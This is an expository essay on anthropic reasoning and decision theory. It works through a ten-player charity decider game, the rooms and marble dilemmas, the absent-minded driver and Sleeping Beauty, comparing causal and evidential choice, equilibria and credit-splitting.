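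One LessWrong reader suggested a reason to count only deciders, which is that decision theory has no place for people who never get to decide, so hearing "you are not a decider" is equivalent to dying. Taken literally, this would mean that the coin determines how many people there are. Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, separates such cases from ordinary ones. A "classical observer" exists before the experiment, whatever its outcome. The existence or number of "anthropic observers" depends on the outcome, and for them there are two main ways to assign probabilities. One weights each outcome by the number of observers in it, and the other keeps the coin's original probabilities. If heads created one person and tails created nine, a person who found herself alive would assign tails a probability of 0.9 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

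All ten players are classical observers. Ruth is in her room whether or not the organiser picks her, and she could be told that she is not a decider. Barlow also states a principle of equivalent information, under which two people with the same information about an experiment should assign the same probabilities to its outcome. In Barlow's example, an outsider rings a particular cell, whose number the occupant also knows, and somebody answers, so the two now have the same information. Barlow notes that some writers reject such principles for anthropic observers, but the principle is hard to reject in Ruth's case. A friend who rang her room and heard that she was a decider would assign tails a probability of 0.9 by ordinary conditional probability, and Ruth has no further information that could justify a different number.

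Barlow shows that the main principles for anthropic observers conflict unless the number of observers is fixed. In the rooms dilemma it is fixed, because the experimenter makes twenty copies whichever digit he finds. If a copy who sees green counts all twenty, both methods put the probability of heads at 0.9. The answer changes only if she excludes the copies in red rooms.

Some people would still deny that the players' case settles the copies' case. The essay *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* objects to treating the creation of people in rooms as equivalent to the assignment of existing people to rooms. It argues that it is circular to simply assume this equivalence and then use it to support an assumption about copies. A reader replied that anyone who treats the two differently has to explain why the difference should matter in probability theory. Ruth's 0.9 doesn't depend on who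 is right about the copies.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, thinks that the emphasis on observers was a mistake from the start. In one well-known thought experiment, three people receive emeralds in an early century and five thousand others receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know the century, it seems sensible to bet on the later one and to give it a probability of 5000/5003. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three from one group and five thousand from another, and asks where the ball in your hand came from. The intuition and the calculation stay the same. He thinks the difficulty arises whenever the selection method is unspecified, whether the things selected are marbles, wolves or minds.

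His example with two boxes shows that what you can infer from a marble depends on how it was chosen. One box contains a single marble and the other a hundred. If someone chooses a box by a fair coin and then shows you a marble from it, the boxes remain equally likely, because you were going to see a marble in either case. If she instead draws from all 101 marbles together, the marble almost certainly came from the fuller box. A puzzle about coloured jackets depends on the same point. If a coin lands heads, God creates one person with a red jacket; if it lands tails, he creates one with a red jacket and a million with blue ones. A person learns nothing from seeing her red jacket if she knew from the outset that it would be red, but she may learn a good deal if she knew only that she would have a jacket.

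By that test, Ruth's role is evidence. Under the rules, she was certain to learn her role but not certain to be a decider. The rules also specify how the organiser picks deciders. The fact that someone is a decider is like the jacket that was going to be red no matter what.

Burock also makes a more radical argument, against the idea of a reference class of observers. He claims that if a thousand marbles are truly indistinguishable, treating each as a separate outcome is unjustified, and that the same goes for experiences nobody can tell apart. This can't be right where there is a physical draw. A bag with 999 identical white marbles and one black one yields a white marble 999 times in 1000, even though no one could say which white marble was drawn. The argument is more plausible for copies who wake up in rooms, since no one draws them from anything. But in this game the organiser draws his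 deciders from ten named people, and he could publish the odds in advance.

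## When each decider chooses independently

Ruth can keep her credence of 0.9 in tails and still doubt the $910. That figure depends on what eight other people say if the coin landed tails. If she expects them all to keep a promise to say "nay", she can't bring about the donation it is based on. She needs to know how much her own answer adds, given what the others will do. A decider makes an independent choice when she compares her options while holding the other deciders' answers fixed.

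### The other deciders' answers

Suppose Ruth expects the others to keep the pledge. If she also says "nay", the charity gets $700 however the coin landed. If she says "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads, where she is the only decider, and nothing on tails, where the other eight deciders say "nay". The expected donation from saying "yea" is therefore 0.1 × $100 = $10.

Now suppose she expects the others to say "yea". Saying "yea" too is worth $910, as before. Saying "nay" pays $700 on heads and nothing on tails, so it is worth 0.1 × $700 = $70.

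| | Ruth says "yea" | Ruth says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| The others would say "yea" | $910 | $70 |
| The others would say "nay" | $10 | $700 |

Ruth's original calculation compared $910 with $700. Those figures are in different rows, and she can't move between rows by changing her own answer.

In either row, Ruth does best by matching the others. Both unanimous policies are therefore equilibria, meaning no player can raise the expected donation by changing only her own strategy. If Ruth believes the pledge, breaking it costs the charity $690 on average, even though she is 90% sure the coin landed tails.

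Ruth would have reached the same verdict before the flip. A lone "yea" player lowers the value of the policy from $700 to $355 when everyone else would say "nay", and a lone "nay" player lowers it from $550 to $130 when everyone else would say "yea". These losses of $345 and $420 are half of the $690 and $840 in the table, because Ruth is a decider in half the rounds and her strategy makes no difference in the other half. Those other rounds add the same amount to both of her options, so updating on her role cannot change which is better. They do affect the result when she compares whole policies, because a change of policy then changes what somebody else says.

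Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, distinguish these two ways of measuring what a player gains by departing from a plan. She can measure the gain from her present situation onwards, or from the start of the game, which multiplies it by the probability of ever reaching that situation. They recommend the second for teams. For Ruth, measuring from the start only halves the numbers.

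The best choice for the group may not be the best choice for a single player, and the two are easy to confuse. One reader of Neal's essay on the marble game argued that someone with a green ball should refuse the bet even if she expected everyone else to accept, because a charity would lose money over many rounds if everyone accepted. Neal replied, and the reader agreed, that the charity loses an average of $20 if all twenty players always accept, but $22.80 if one player always refuses while the other nineteen accept. Her refusal matters only when she holds a green ball, and in nine out of ten such cases it blocks a winning bet.

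### If the others might waver

Ruth may be unsure what the others will do. Suppose each of them, independently, says "yea" with probability p if she is a decider. On tails, all eight of the others say "yea" with probability p^8 and all eight say "nay" with probability (1−p)^8, so Ruth expects

- from "yea": 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1000p^8 = 10 + 900p^8
- from "nay": 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 700(1−p)^8 = 70 + 630(1−p)^8

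| p | "Yea" is worth | "Nay" is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $700 |
| 0.05 | $10 | $488 |
| 0.1 | $10 | $341 |
| 0.5 | $14 | $72 |
| 0.713 | $70 | $70 |
| 0.8 | $161 | $70 |
| 0.9 | $397 | $70 |
| 1 | $910 | $70 |

"Nay" remains the better answer until p reaches about 0.713. Ruth could still do best by keeping the pledge even if she thought each of the other deciders would probably break it. Eight people who could each go either way, and who choose independently, will rarely all give the same answer. On tails, then, the charity will probably get nothing whatever she says, so her answer matters mainly on heads.

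That tolerance depends on the others wavering separately. More generally, let P be the probability, if the coin landed tails, that the other eight all say "yea", and Q the probability that they all say "nay". "Yea" is then worth 10 + 900P and "nay" is worth 70 + 630Q. A reader of the post about deciders wrote down nearly this comparison but put 700 where 630 belongs. With 700, "nay" among people certain to say "nay" would be worth $770, which is more than the charity can ever receive that way. The reader's inequality also ran in the wrong direction, so that "yea" became easier to justify the more reliably the others would match a "nay". The correct condition for "yea" is

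P > 1/15 + 0.7Q

Suppose Ruth is certain that the other eight will all give the same answer but doesn't know which. Then Q = 1 − P, and "yea" is better once P exceeds about 0.45. So Ruth can strongly suspect that individuals are careless and still do best by keeping the pledge, but a much weaker suspicion that the others have all done the $910 calculation and changed their minds together is enough to make breaking it better. The second suspicion is more natural here, since everyone in the game has the same evidence and goal.

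### The slope of the policy's value

These individual comparisons have an exact relation to the value of the shared policy. The slope of V(p), the expected donation when every decider says "yea" with probability p, is

V′(p) = −300 + 4500p^8 − 3150(1−p)^8

Write D(p) for the advantage of "yea" over "nay" to a single decider who has updated and holds the others fixed:

D(p) = −60 + 900p^8 − 630(1−p)^8

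Each term of V′(p) is five times the matching term of D(p), so V′(p) = 5 × D(p).

The expected number of deciders is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. Suppose all ten players raise p by ε. Each decider's answer then changes from "nay" to "yea" with probability ε, so an average of 5ε answers change per round. The chance that two change in the same round is on the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. Nearly all of the effect on the donation therefore comes from one decider changing her answer while the others keep theirs, which is the change Ruth evaluates.

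This result requires the credence of 0.9. An average round has five deciders, 4.5 from tails and 0.5 from heads, so nine tenths of the changed answers occur on tails. If Ruth used 0.5 instead, she would sometimes choose wrongly. At p = 0.8, she would value "yea" at $134 and "nay" at $350, and so say "nay". With 0.9, she values them at $161 and $70 and says "yea". This is the right choice because, from p = 0.8, the charity gains if everyone becomes a little more inclined to say "yea". Ape in the coat's proposal that deciders should use 0.5 for the group's bet works for comparing unanimous policies, but it fails for weighing one decider's answer when the others' answers are held fixed.

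The same relation holds in Neal's reversed marble game, in which the best policy is to accept with probability of about 0.955. The expected number of green-ball holders is ten, so the slope of the policy's value is ten times the amount that a single holder expects to gain by accepting. At the best probability the slope is zero, so a holder who has updated and trusts the others to follow the plan is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Neal found it a little disappointing that Bayesian decision theory permits her to randomise as agreed but gives her no positive reason to do so.

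In the ten-player game, a shared policy passes the individual test at three values of p. At p = 0 a decider strictly prefers "nay", and at p = 1 she strictly prefers "yea". At p = 0.713 she is indifferent, so randomising with that probability is also an equilibrium, even though it is the lowest point of the curve, worth only $160. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good. The identity does guarantee that the best shared policy passes. If a decider could do better by moving towards some answer, the curve would slope upward in that direction, so everyone could do better by moving slightly the same way, and the policy would not be the best.

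### How far the result extends

The guarantee doesn't depend on the particular numbers. When people share a single payoff, the best combination of strategies must be an equilibrium, because if one person could improve the result by changing strategy alone, the new combination would be better. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner made this point in 1972. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used such properties of common-interest games to study elections whose voters want the same outcome but have different information. Whenever honest voting by everyone does well, some equilibrium does well too, and if the voters' situations are alike, there is such an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy.

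That last clause takes more proof than the rest, because the best policy among those that treat everyone alike may be worse than some division of roles. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that no single person can improve on such a policy by changing only her own answers. Their proof also covers a shared policy that is only better than its close neighbours. It generalises the argument about ε. If one player could gain by switching to some answer, the group could gain by having everyone shift a sufficiently small amount of probability towards it, because almost always at most one person's answer would change.

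The theorem requires a common payoff and players in interchangeable positions. The ten players meet the second condition despite their different roles, because they choose the policy before the organiser has picked anyone and each has the same chance of every role. If the players' payoffs differ slightly, or the policy is slightly off the optimum, nobody can gain more than a correspondingly small amount by departing from it.

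The best shared rule can also fail the individual test when the deciders cannot randomise. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same one. If the taxis must follow the same rule without randomising, the best they can get is 1, and either could raise it to 2 by switching alone. If both toss fair coins, the average is 1.5, and neither can improve on that while the other keeps tossing. Always accepting fails the individual test in the same way in Neal's reversed marble game, where a green-ball holder who trusts the rest to accept gains $5.60 on average by refusing.

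In another version of the taxi game, each group is so large that it needs both taxis. The payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but now it is the worst shared policy, as p = 0.713 is for the ten players.

Emmons and colleagues also ask whether a good shared policy remains stable when several players make small changes in different directions. Apart from certain games with ties, it does if and only if it involves no randomising. The pledges "nay" and "yea" are both stable in this sense. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, between 36% and 60% of the best shared policies they found were randomised, so this stability is far from universal.

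Jessica Taylor proved a related result in 2016, as part of the decision-theory discussions on the Alignment Forum. Emmons and colleagues cite her proof as similar to theirs. She considered an agent that receives an observation, acts, and forgets, possibly many times. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, so a causal agent holds its actions on other occasions fixed. Taylor showed that every policy an updateless agent might choose is also acceptable to a causal agent, provided that the causal agent weights each possible situation by how often it would arise under that policy.

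This weighting amounts to the self-indication assumption for copies in rooms and is ordinary conditionalisation for the ten players. Like the other proofs, Taylor's moves a little probability from a worse act to a better one. It assumes that one can count the occasions on which the agent acts. Taylor left open how to extend the proof to problems in which someone predicts the agent by reasoning about it rather than by running a copy.

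Every best policy passes the causal test, but so do some worse ones. This means some LessWrong writers have overstated the result by claiming that updateless choice and causal choice with this kind of update are the same thing.

### Allowing for mistakes

In the ten-player game, a decider who trusts the pledge has a strict reason to keep it, because the charity gets nothing if the deciders disagree on tails. Yudkowsky's rooms dilemma has no penalty for conflicting answers, so its copies have a weaker reason to keep to their plan. A single refusal stops the deal, so if the others will all refuse, it makes no difference whether one copy keeps to the plan.

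Game theorists often settle such ties by asking what a player should do if the others occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium that remains one as these mistakes become ever rarer is called trembling-hand perfect, after the image of a player whose hand slips. Taylor applied the idea to the rooms dilemma. Suppose each copy means to refuse but says "yes" by accident 1% of the time. If there are eighteen copies in green rooms, the other seventeen all say "yes" with probability 0.01^17, or one in 10^34. If there are two, the other one says "yes" with probability 0.01. A copy in a green room is 90% confident that there are eighteen, but if her answer matters, there are almost certainly only two, and a "yes" then loses $52. Refusing is therefore better by about five cents on average.

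Neal's calculation for the marble game covers every size of mistake. If each of the other green-ball holders accepts with probability p, one who accepts expects to gain

0.9 × 12p^17 − 0.1 × 52p

This is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.955. Someone who has agreed to refuse therefore has good reason to refuse unless they are nearly certain that the others will accept.

The advice reverses when each decider is nearly certain that the others will accept. If the plan is to accept and each of the others fails to do so 1% of the time, accepting is worth $3.96 and refusing is worth nothing. So unanimous acceptance is also trembling-hand perfect, although it loses $20 a round on average. Allowing for mistakes therefore gives the copies a positive reason to keep the bad plan as well as a good one.

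### The absent-minded driver

Economists had argued about a one-person version of this problem years before the rooms dilemma. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a driver whose route has two identical-looking motorway exits. When he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1.

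If the driver must do the same thing at both exits, he plans to continue, because that gets him 1 and leaving gets him 0. When he comes to an exit, he knows that this plan takes him past both, so he gives each a probability of one half. Leaving now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (2016) notes is twice the value of going straight on. He always knew that he would come to an exit, so he has apparently changed his mind without learning anything. The reasoning can also lead him back to continuing. In a passage reproduced in the notes *Paradox of the absentminded driver*, Piccione and Rubinstein observe that if he concludes he would have left at any exit, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

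Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when driving, but that there is no inconsistency. Randomising shows why. If he continues with probability q at each exit, the plan is worth 4q(1−q) + q², which is greatest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Under that plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he finds himself at an exit, he should give the first a weight of 3/5 and the second 2/5. Holding his behaviour at the other exit fixed, he gets:

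- from leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- from continuing: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The 2 in the second line is his expected payoff after passing the first exit, if he then continues with probability 2/3. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change the plan. The slope identity also holds here, with the expected number of exits he reaches, 1 + q, in place of the number of deciders, five.

The apparent payoff of 2 for leaving, against 1 for continuing, was therefore a valid sign that leaving some of the time is better than always continuing. It would be a mistake to turn advice about one exit into a rule for both, because a driver who always leaves does so at the first exit and gets nothing.

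In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) told their critics that they had wanted to expose faults in the usual model of forgetful decision-making. The model does leave open whether a driver who changes his mind at one exit should expect to have changed it at the other too. Ruth has a better reason than the driver to treat the other choices as fixed, since eight other people would be making them.

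Tewolde and colleagues show that a plan can pass the causal test and still be much worse than another plan. In one example, a driver gets 6 if he continues twice and then leaves, and otherwise gets nothing. Always leaving is worth 0, but it passes the test because if he continued at just one exit, he would leave at the next and still get nothing. Continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit would be worth 8/9. In another example, someone chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Going right both times pays 2, going left both times pays 1, and going once each way pays nothing. Always going right and always going left are both equilibria, and they remain equilibria if the payoff for going right twice is raised to a million. There is therefore no limit on how much a group might lose by settling on the worse equilibrium.

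Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what one would expect on learning that one had done them, rules out the first of these plans but not the second. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, a driver who considers tossing a coin at this exit assumes that he tosses one at every exit. That is worth 0.75, so he rejects always leaving. But his choice is evidence only about choices made in the same situation. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that the two theories yield the same equilibria whenever no situation can recur within a single play. The ten players meet this condition if "Ruth is a decider" and "Tom is a decider" count as different situations, but not if everyone who becomes a decider counts as being in the same one.

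Finding the best plan is much harder than finding a causal equilibrium, which is a plan that no small adjustment improves, to a first approximation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, report that a leading commercial program, which guarantees the best plan when it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. They then searched 61 test problems for causal equilibria. Methods that adjust each choice according to how much better the alternatives would have done were often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary uphill search and found plans at least as good. Neither approach guarantees the best plan. In the ten-player game, for example, an uphill search on V(p) that starts from p = 0.8 climbs to unanimous "yea" and stops there, at $550, which is less than the best plan earns.

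### Which equilibrium the deciders would choose

Ruth can use the equilibrium analysis to decide what to do once she has a view about what the others will do, but she can't get that view from the analysis. A later reader of Neal's essay, who supported causal decision theory, accepted the calculations but hesitated to call the problem solved. If the others stick to the plan, one has no reason to depart from it, but what justifies assuming that they will? In the ten-player game, the obvious answer is that they promised to, and that each of them has a strict reason to keep her promise if she trusts the others to keep theirs.

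This answer is open to doubt because the deciders themselves would prefer the other equilibrium. Ruth still ranks unanimous "yea", at $910, above unanimous "nay", at $700, and each decider can work out that the rest do too. If this leads Ruth to think there is a more than 45% chance that the others have all switched to "yea", and that otherwise they have all stayed with "nay", she should switch too.

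Neal denies that the preference is inconsistent with the earlier agreement. Someone with a green ball has evidence that unanimous acceptance would make money. Neal thinks she would be right to force everyone to accept if she could, which would have an expected gain of $5.60. Since she can't, he thinks her preference has no practical importance. By the same reasoning, Ruth can wish that all the deciders were saying "yea" and still say "nay" herself.

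But the wish doesn't depend on how the coin landed. If the deciders were asked in their separate rooms which of the two equilibria they would rather all be in, they would choose "yea" in every round, including rounds with only one decider.

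## When one decider's answer stands for all

Every decider would prefer that they all say "yea", so Ruth may wonder why she should treat the others' answers as fixed. They share her goal and her evidence, and whatever reasoning persuades her will probably persuade them too. A decider makes a linked choice when she assumes that every other decider will give the same answer she does.

On that assumption the deciders never disagree, so Ruth's figures are again $910 for "yea" and $700 for "nay". A linked chooser, unlike an independent one, can compare these figures because she expects the other eight to change with her.

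"Yea" can be the better answer even if the link between Ruth's answer and the others' is imperfect. Suppose that on tails the other eight all match her answer with probability r, whichever answer she gives. "Yea" is then worth 10 + 900r and "nay" 70 + 630r, so "yea" is better if r exceeds 2/9. But this assumes the others are as likely to match a "yea" as a "nay", and the pledge is a reason to doubt that. If they were certain to match a "nay", "yea" would be better only if they matched it with a probability above about 77%.

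Ruth's answer doesn't cause anyone else's, so under causal decision theory she should ignore the link between her answer and the others'. Under evidential decision theory, she should take the link into account because her answer is evidence about theirs. The table shows the effect of each assumption.

| Credence in tails | The others' answers | "Yea" is worth | "Nay" is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fixed at "nay" | $50 | $700 |
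| 0.5 | the same as hers | $550 | $700 |
| 0.9 | fixed at "nay" | $10 | $700 |
| 0.9 | the same as hers | $910 | $700 |

If the others would keep the pledge, "yea" is the better answer only when Ruth both updates towards tails and attributes the whole group's result to her answer. If she does both, her conclusion really conflicts with the pledge.

### Dividing the credit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a fix in conversation with Yudkowsky, who reported it alongside the rooms dilemma. A copy in a green room should count herself only partly responsible for what all the green-room copies do together. In the paperclip variant, she is responsible for 1/18 of the one paperclip gained on heads and half of the three lost on tails. Her expected result is 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so she refuses, as she had planned.

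In the ten-player game, a decider would take credit for a ninth of the donation on tails and all of it on heads. Readers of *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?*, the LessWrong post that put the puzzle in terms of deciders, worked out the result:

- "yea": 0.9 × $1000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110
- "nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

One of them took the shares literally, supposing that the organiser splits the money equally among the deciders and each passes her part on to the charity. Before the flip, a player expects to pass on $55 under the pledge "yea" and $70 under the pledge "nay". When she learns that she is a decider, which had a probability of one half, both figures double, so "nay" still gives more.

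This works for any payoffs and any numbers of deciders, provided that every player has the same chance of selection. Let s be a state of the coin with prior probability P(s), in which the organiser picks n_s deciders from N players, and let D_s be the donation if they all follow a given policy. A player's chance of being a decider in that state is n_s/N. If E[n] is the expected number of deciders, Bayes' rule gives

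P(s | decider) = P(s) × n_s / E[n]

She now divides each donation by the number of deciders who share it:

sum over s of P(s | decider) × D_s/n_s = sum over s of P(s) × D_s / E[n] = V / E[n]

The update weights each state s by n_s, and her division by n_s cancels that weight. The result is V, the policy's value before the flip, divided by E[n], which is the same for every policy. In this game E[n] is five, so $550 becomes $110 and $700 becomes $140. A state without deciders would drop out of the sum, but no policy could affect the donation there.

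Using shares to choose the better policy depends on everyone having an equal chance of being a decider. Suppose the organiser always makes Ruth a decider and adds eight of the others on tails, and unanimous "yea" on tails now earns $1500. "Yea" is the better policy, at $800 against $700. Ruth learns nothing from being a decider, so her credence in tails stays at 0.5, and with shares she values "yea" at 0.5 × $1500/9 + 0.5 × $100 = $133 and "nay" at $389. She therefore prefers the worse policy, because dividing the payoff among the deciders cancels an update toward tails that she never made.

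If she instead divided each donation by her own chance of being selected in that state, she would rank the policies correctly in both games. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by that same chance, so dividing by it cancels the update.

### Is the division ad hoc?

Yudkowsky's first reaction to Bostrom's suggestion was "Ewwww", although he wasn't comfortable with the alternative either. The suggestion is distasteful because the players care about the donation, not their share of the credit. A decider's answer also isn't a ninth as important on tails, since any of the nine can turn $1000 into nothing by saying "nay".

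Dividing the tails donations by nine gives the wrong answer when the deciders choose independently. If each of the others would say "yea" with probability 0.8, Ruth should say "yea", which is worth $161 to her against $70 for "nay". After the division, these values become $27 and $70, so she would wrongly say "nay".

The defence of dividing credit among the deciders is that it applies only to linked choices, where it corrects double counting. When everyone says "yea" on tails, nine deciders each credit themselves with $1000, claiming $9000 in total for a $1000 donation. On heads, one decider claims $100. The claims average $4550 a round, an average of five deciders times $910 each, while the charity receives $550 on average. If each decider claims only a share of the donation, the claims add up to what the charity gets.

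Ruth's $910 would be correct if each decider's answer determined a separate donation. The policy "yea" would then raise 0.5 × $9000 + 0.5 × $100 = $4550 on average, and "nay" would raise $3500. The group would choose "yea" before the flip, and each decider would agree afterwards. Tails would produce nine donations and heads only one, so a credence of 0.9 in tails would weight them correctly. A reader of Yudkowsky's dilemma said that the copy in a green room makes this mistake, reasoning as if she had a game of her own.

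The actual game has one donation. When a linked decider writes down $1000, she has already counted the other eight answers. If she also weights tails by the number of people who could be in her position, she counts the nine deciders twice.

This explanation answers the objection that the division is arbitrary, but it doesn't give Ruth much of a reason to say "nay". She correctly believes that the charity will receive an average of $910 in rounds like this one if the deciders say "yea". The shares reproduce the group's ranking, so they can persuade her only if she already thinks she should follow that ranking.

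### Linked decisions without a credence

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to find the right decision without first settling the credence. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she was certain to wake up either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings happens on heads.

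At each awakening, Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she gives all her profits to a cause. If she always buys at a price of x pounds, she buys once on heads and twice on tails, so her expected profit is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2. On Sunday, she therefore wants to buy at any price below about 67p. If she cares instead about the average profit per awakening, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she wants to buy only below 50p.

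One would expect the first price from a thirder and the second from a halfer, but both calculations give heads a probability of one half. The prices differ because the two calculations add up the results on tails differently. The ten players serve a cause, like the first Beauty, but their nine answers on tails produce only one donation, so their calculation resembles the second Beauty's.

Beauty's awakenings are identical, so she can be sure that she decides alike in all of them. For people who are not identical, Armstrong introduces a linking, a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads them to decisions that make it true. He illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If both believe they will decide alike,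 both cooperate, so that linking is self-confirming, whereas believing they will decide differently leads both to betray, which makes the belief false.

An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the "non-anthropic" probabilities of the possible worlds.

"All deciders answer alike" is a self-confirming linking among the ten players. If they believe it, they all say "nay" when they use a probability of 0.5 and "yea" when they use 0.9. The linking is true either way, so whether they keep the pledge depends on which probability they are instructed to use, not on the linking.

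That instruction is less clear here than in Sleeping Beauty. Armstrong explains non-anthropic probabilities as those of an outsider, or of someone who doesn't update on her own existence. Ruth's existence was never in doubt, and an outsider who heard about her role would also be 90% confident of tails. She gets "nay" only if she takes the instruction to mean setting aside the organiser's message as well. That reading fits Armstrong's remark that his theory is an anthropic version of updateless decision theory, but it means setting aside ordinary evidence.

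He presents the theory only as a way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory. He also grants that a causal decision theorist has no reason to adopt a linking once she faces the choice. But a common ancestor of the agents would want them to adopt every such linking, and the ten players are in a similar position when they meet before the flip.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Many philosophers have tried to settle Beauty's credence with a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins her $15 on tails and loses her $15 on heads. At each awakening, she can take a bet that wins her $10 on heads and loses her $10 on tails. A halfer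 finds every bet fair, and a small bonus would make her accept them all. On heads she then loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

A halfer who follows evidential decision theory avoids the loss by refusing the second bet. She assumes that on tails she also takes it on the other day, so its expected value is ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5. A thirder who follows causal decision theory also refuses it, because its expected value for her is ⅓ × $10 − ⅔ × $10, or about −$3.33.

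Rachael Briggs (2010) proposed a different Dutch book against an evidential thirder. On Sunday, Beauty gets a bet that pays $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening, she gets a bet that loses $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. Each bet includes a few extra cents to make it attractive. The evidential thirder doubles the $5 because she expects to win it on both days, and she also gives tails twice the weight of heads. She therefore values the awakening bet at −⅓ × $20 + ⅔ × $10 = $0 before the extra cents, accepts it, and loses about $5 overall however the coin lands.

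| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Hitchcock's book works | no sure loss |
| Thirder | no sure loss | Briggs's book works |

Briggs proved that the two safe combinations remain safe in variants of the problem where Beauty has the same information at every awakening. The calculation has to include the number of awakenings exactly once. A causal thirder includes it in the credence, and an evidential halfer includes it in the payoff. A causal halfer leaves it out, and an evidential thirder includes it twice, as a decider does when she arrives at $910.

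*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this result to defend the halfer, arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit Beauty's situation. Others have turned the two combinations into formal tests, which *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares with the plan that is best at the outset. In the evidential test, someone who considers changing her behaviour assumes that she changes it wherever she has the same information, but nowhere else. Her credences follow "generalised double halving", which rules out worlds that don't contain her evidence and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

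Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) proved a result connecting this combination with the best plan. The proof assumes that people act alike exactly when their evidence is identical and care equally about one another's payoffs. Causal theorists have also tried to extend their own combination to problems with a predictor. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study agents who suspect that they are inside the predictor's simulation, where their choice would cause the prediction.

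### Alike but distinguishable

Ruth now seems to have two good options. She could update and choose causally, which leads to the equilibrium analysis, or she could choose evidentially without updating. With the second option, she compares $550 for breaking the pledge with $700 for keeping it, so she keeps it.

But Ruth can't get a credence of 0.5 from the halfer's rule. If she rules out the cases in which she isn't a decider and keeps the relative odds of the rest, she is again 90% confident of tails. Halfers keep their credence at 0.5 in Sleeping Beauty because Beauty was certain to wake up. Ruth wasn't certain to be a decider, so halfers and thirders agree about her.

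She could avoid this in two ways, each of which counts the deciders once. She could leave out her name, so that her only evidence is "There is a decider". That is true in every round, so the rule gives 0.5. All deciders would then be in the same situation, the link between them would be part of the rule, and she would say "nay". Or she could keep her name and treat Tom's situation as different from hers. She would then update to 0.9 and hold Tom's answer fixed.

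The trouble is that Ruth knows her name and also knows that it makes no difference to how anyone reasons. Conitzer built a case with both features. Two women, White and Black, share a bank account and want to maximize its balance. The probability is 1/4 that only White wakes up, 1/4 that only Black does, and 1/2 that both do. Each woman who wakes up can bet $24 and get $33 back if both are awake, for a profit of $9.

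When White wakes up, she assigns a probability of ⅔ to Black being awake too. If she ignores Black's choice, the expected return is $22, and she refuses to pay $24 for it. If she assumes that Black decides as she does, the expected gain is ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4, and she accepts. Yet the policy of accepting loses $3 on average. Her calculation leaves out the case in which Black wakes up alone and loses $24. If the women also take an earlier bet that wins $22 if only one of them wakes up and loses $20 if both do, they lose $2 in every case.

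The same construction works against the ten players. Before the flip, a bookmaker offers them a bet that adds $500 to the donation on heads and subtracts $400 on tails. The bet is worth $50 on average, so they accept. If they keep the pledge, the charity gets $1200 on heads and $300 on tails, an average of $750. If they update and make linked choices, they say "yea", and the charity gets $600 either way. Refusing the bet and saying "nay" would have guaranteed it $700.

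Conitzer finds it implausible that White's choice is no evidence about Black's just because the rooms differ, though an evidential theorist could insist on this. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of some relevant difference between the sides. He thinks the usual combination of halving and evidential choice works because two mistakes cancel, and that they stop cancelling when situations are alike but distinguishable. A later paper, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), similarly argues that Briggs's proof fails if a decision is also evidence about what one does with different information.

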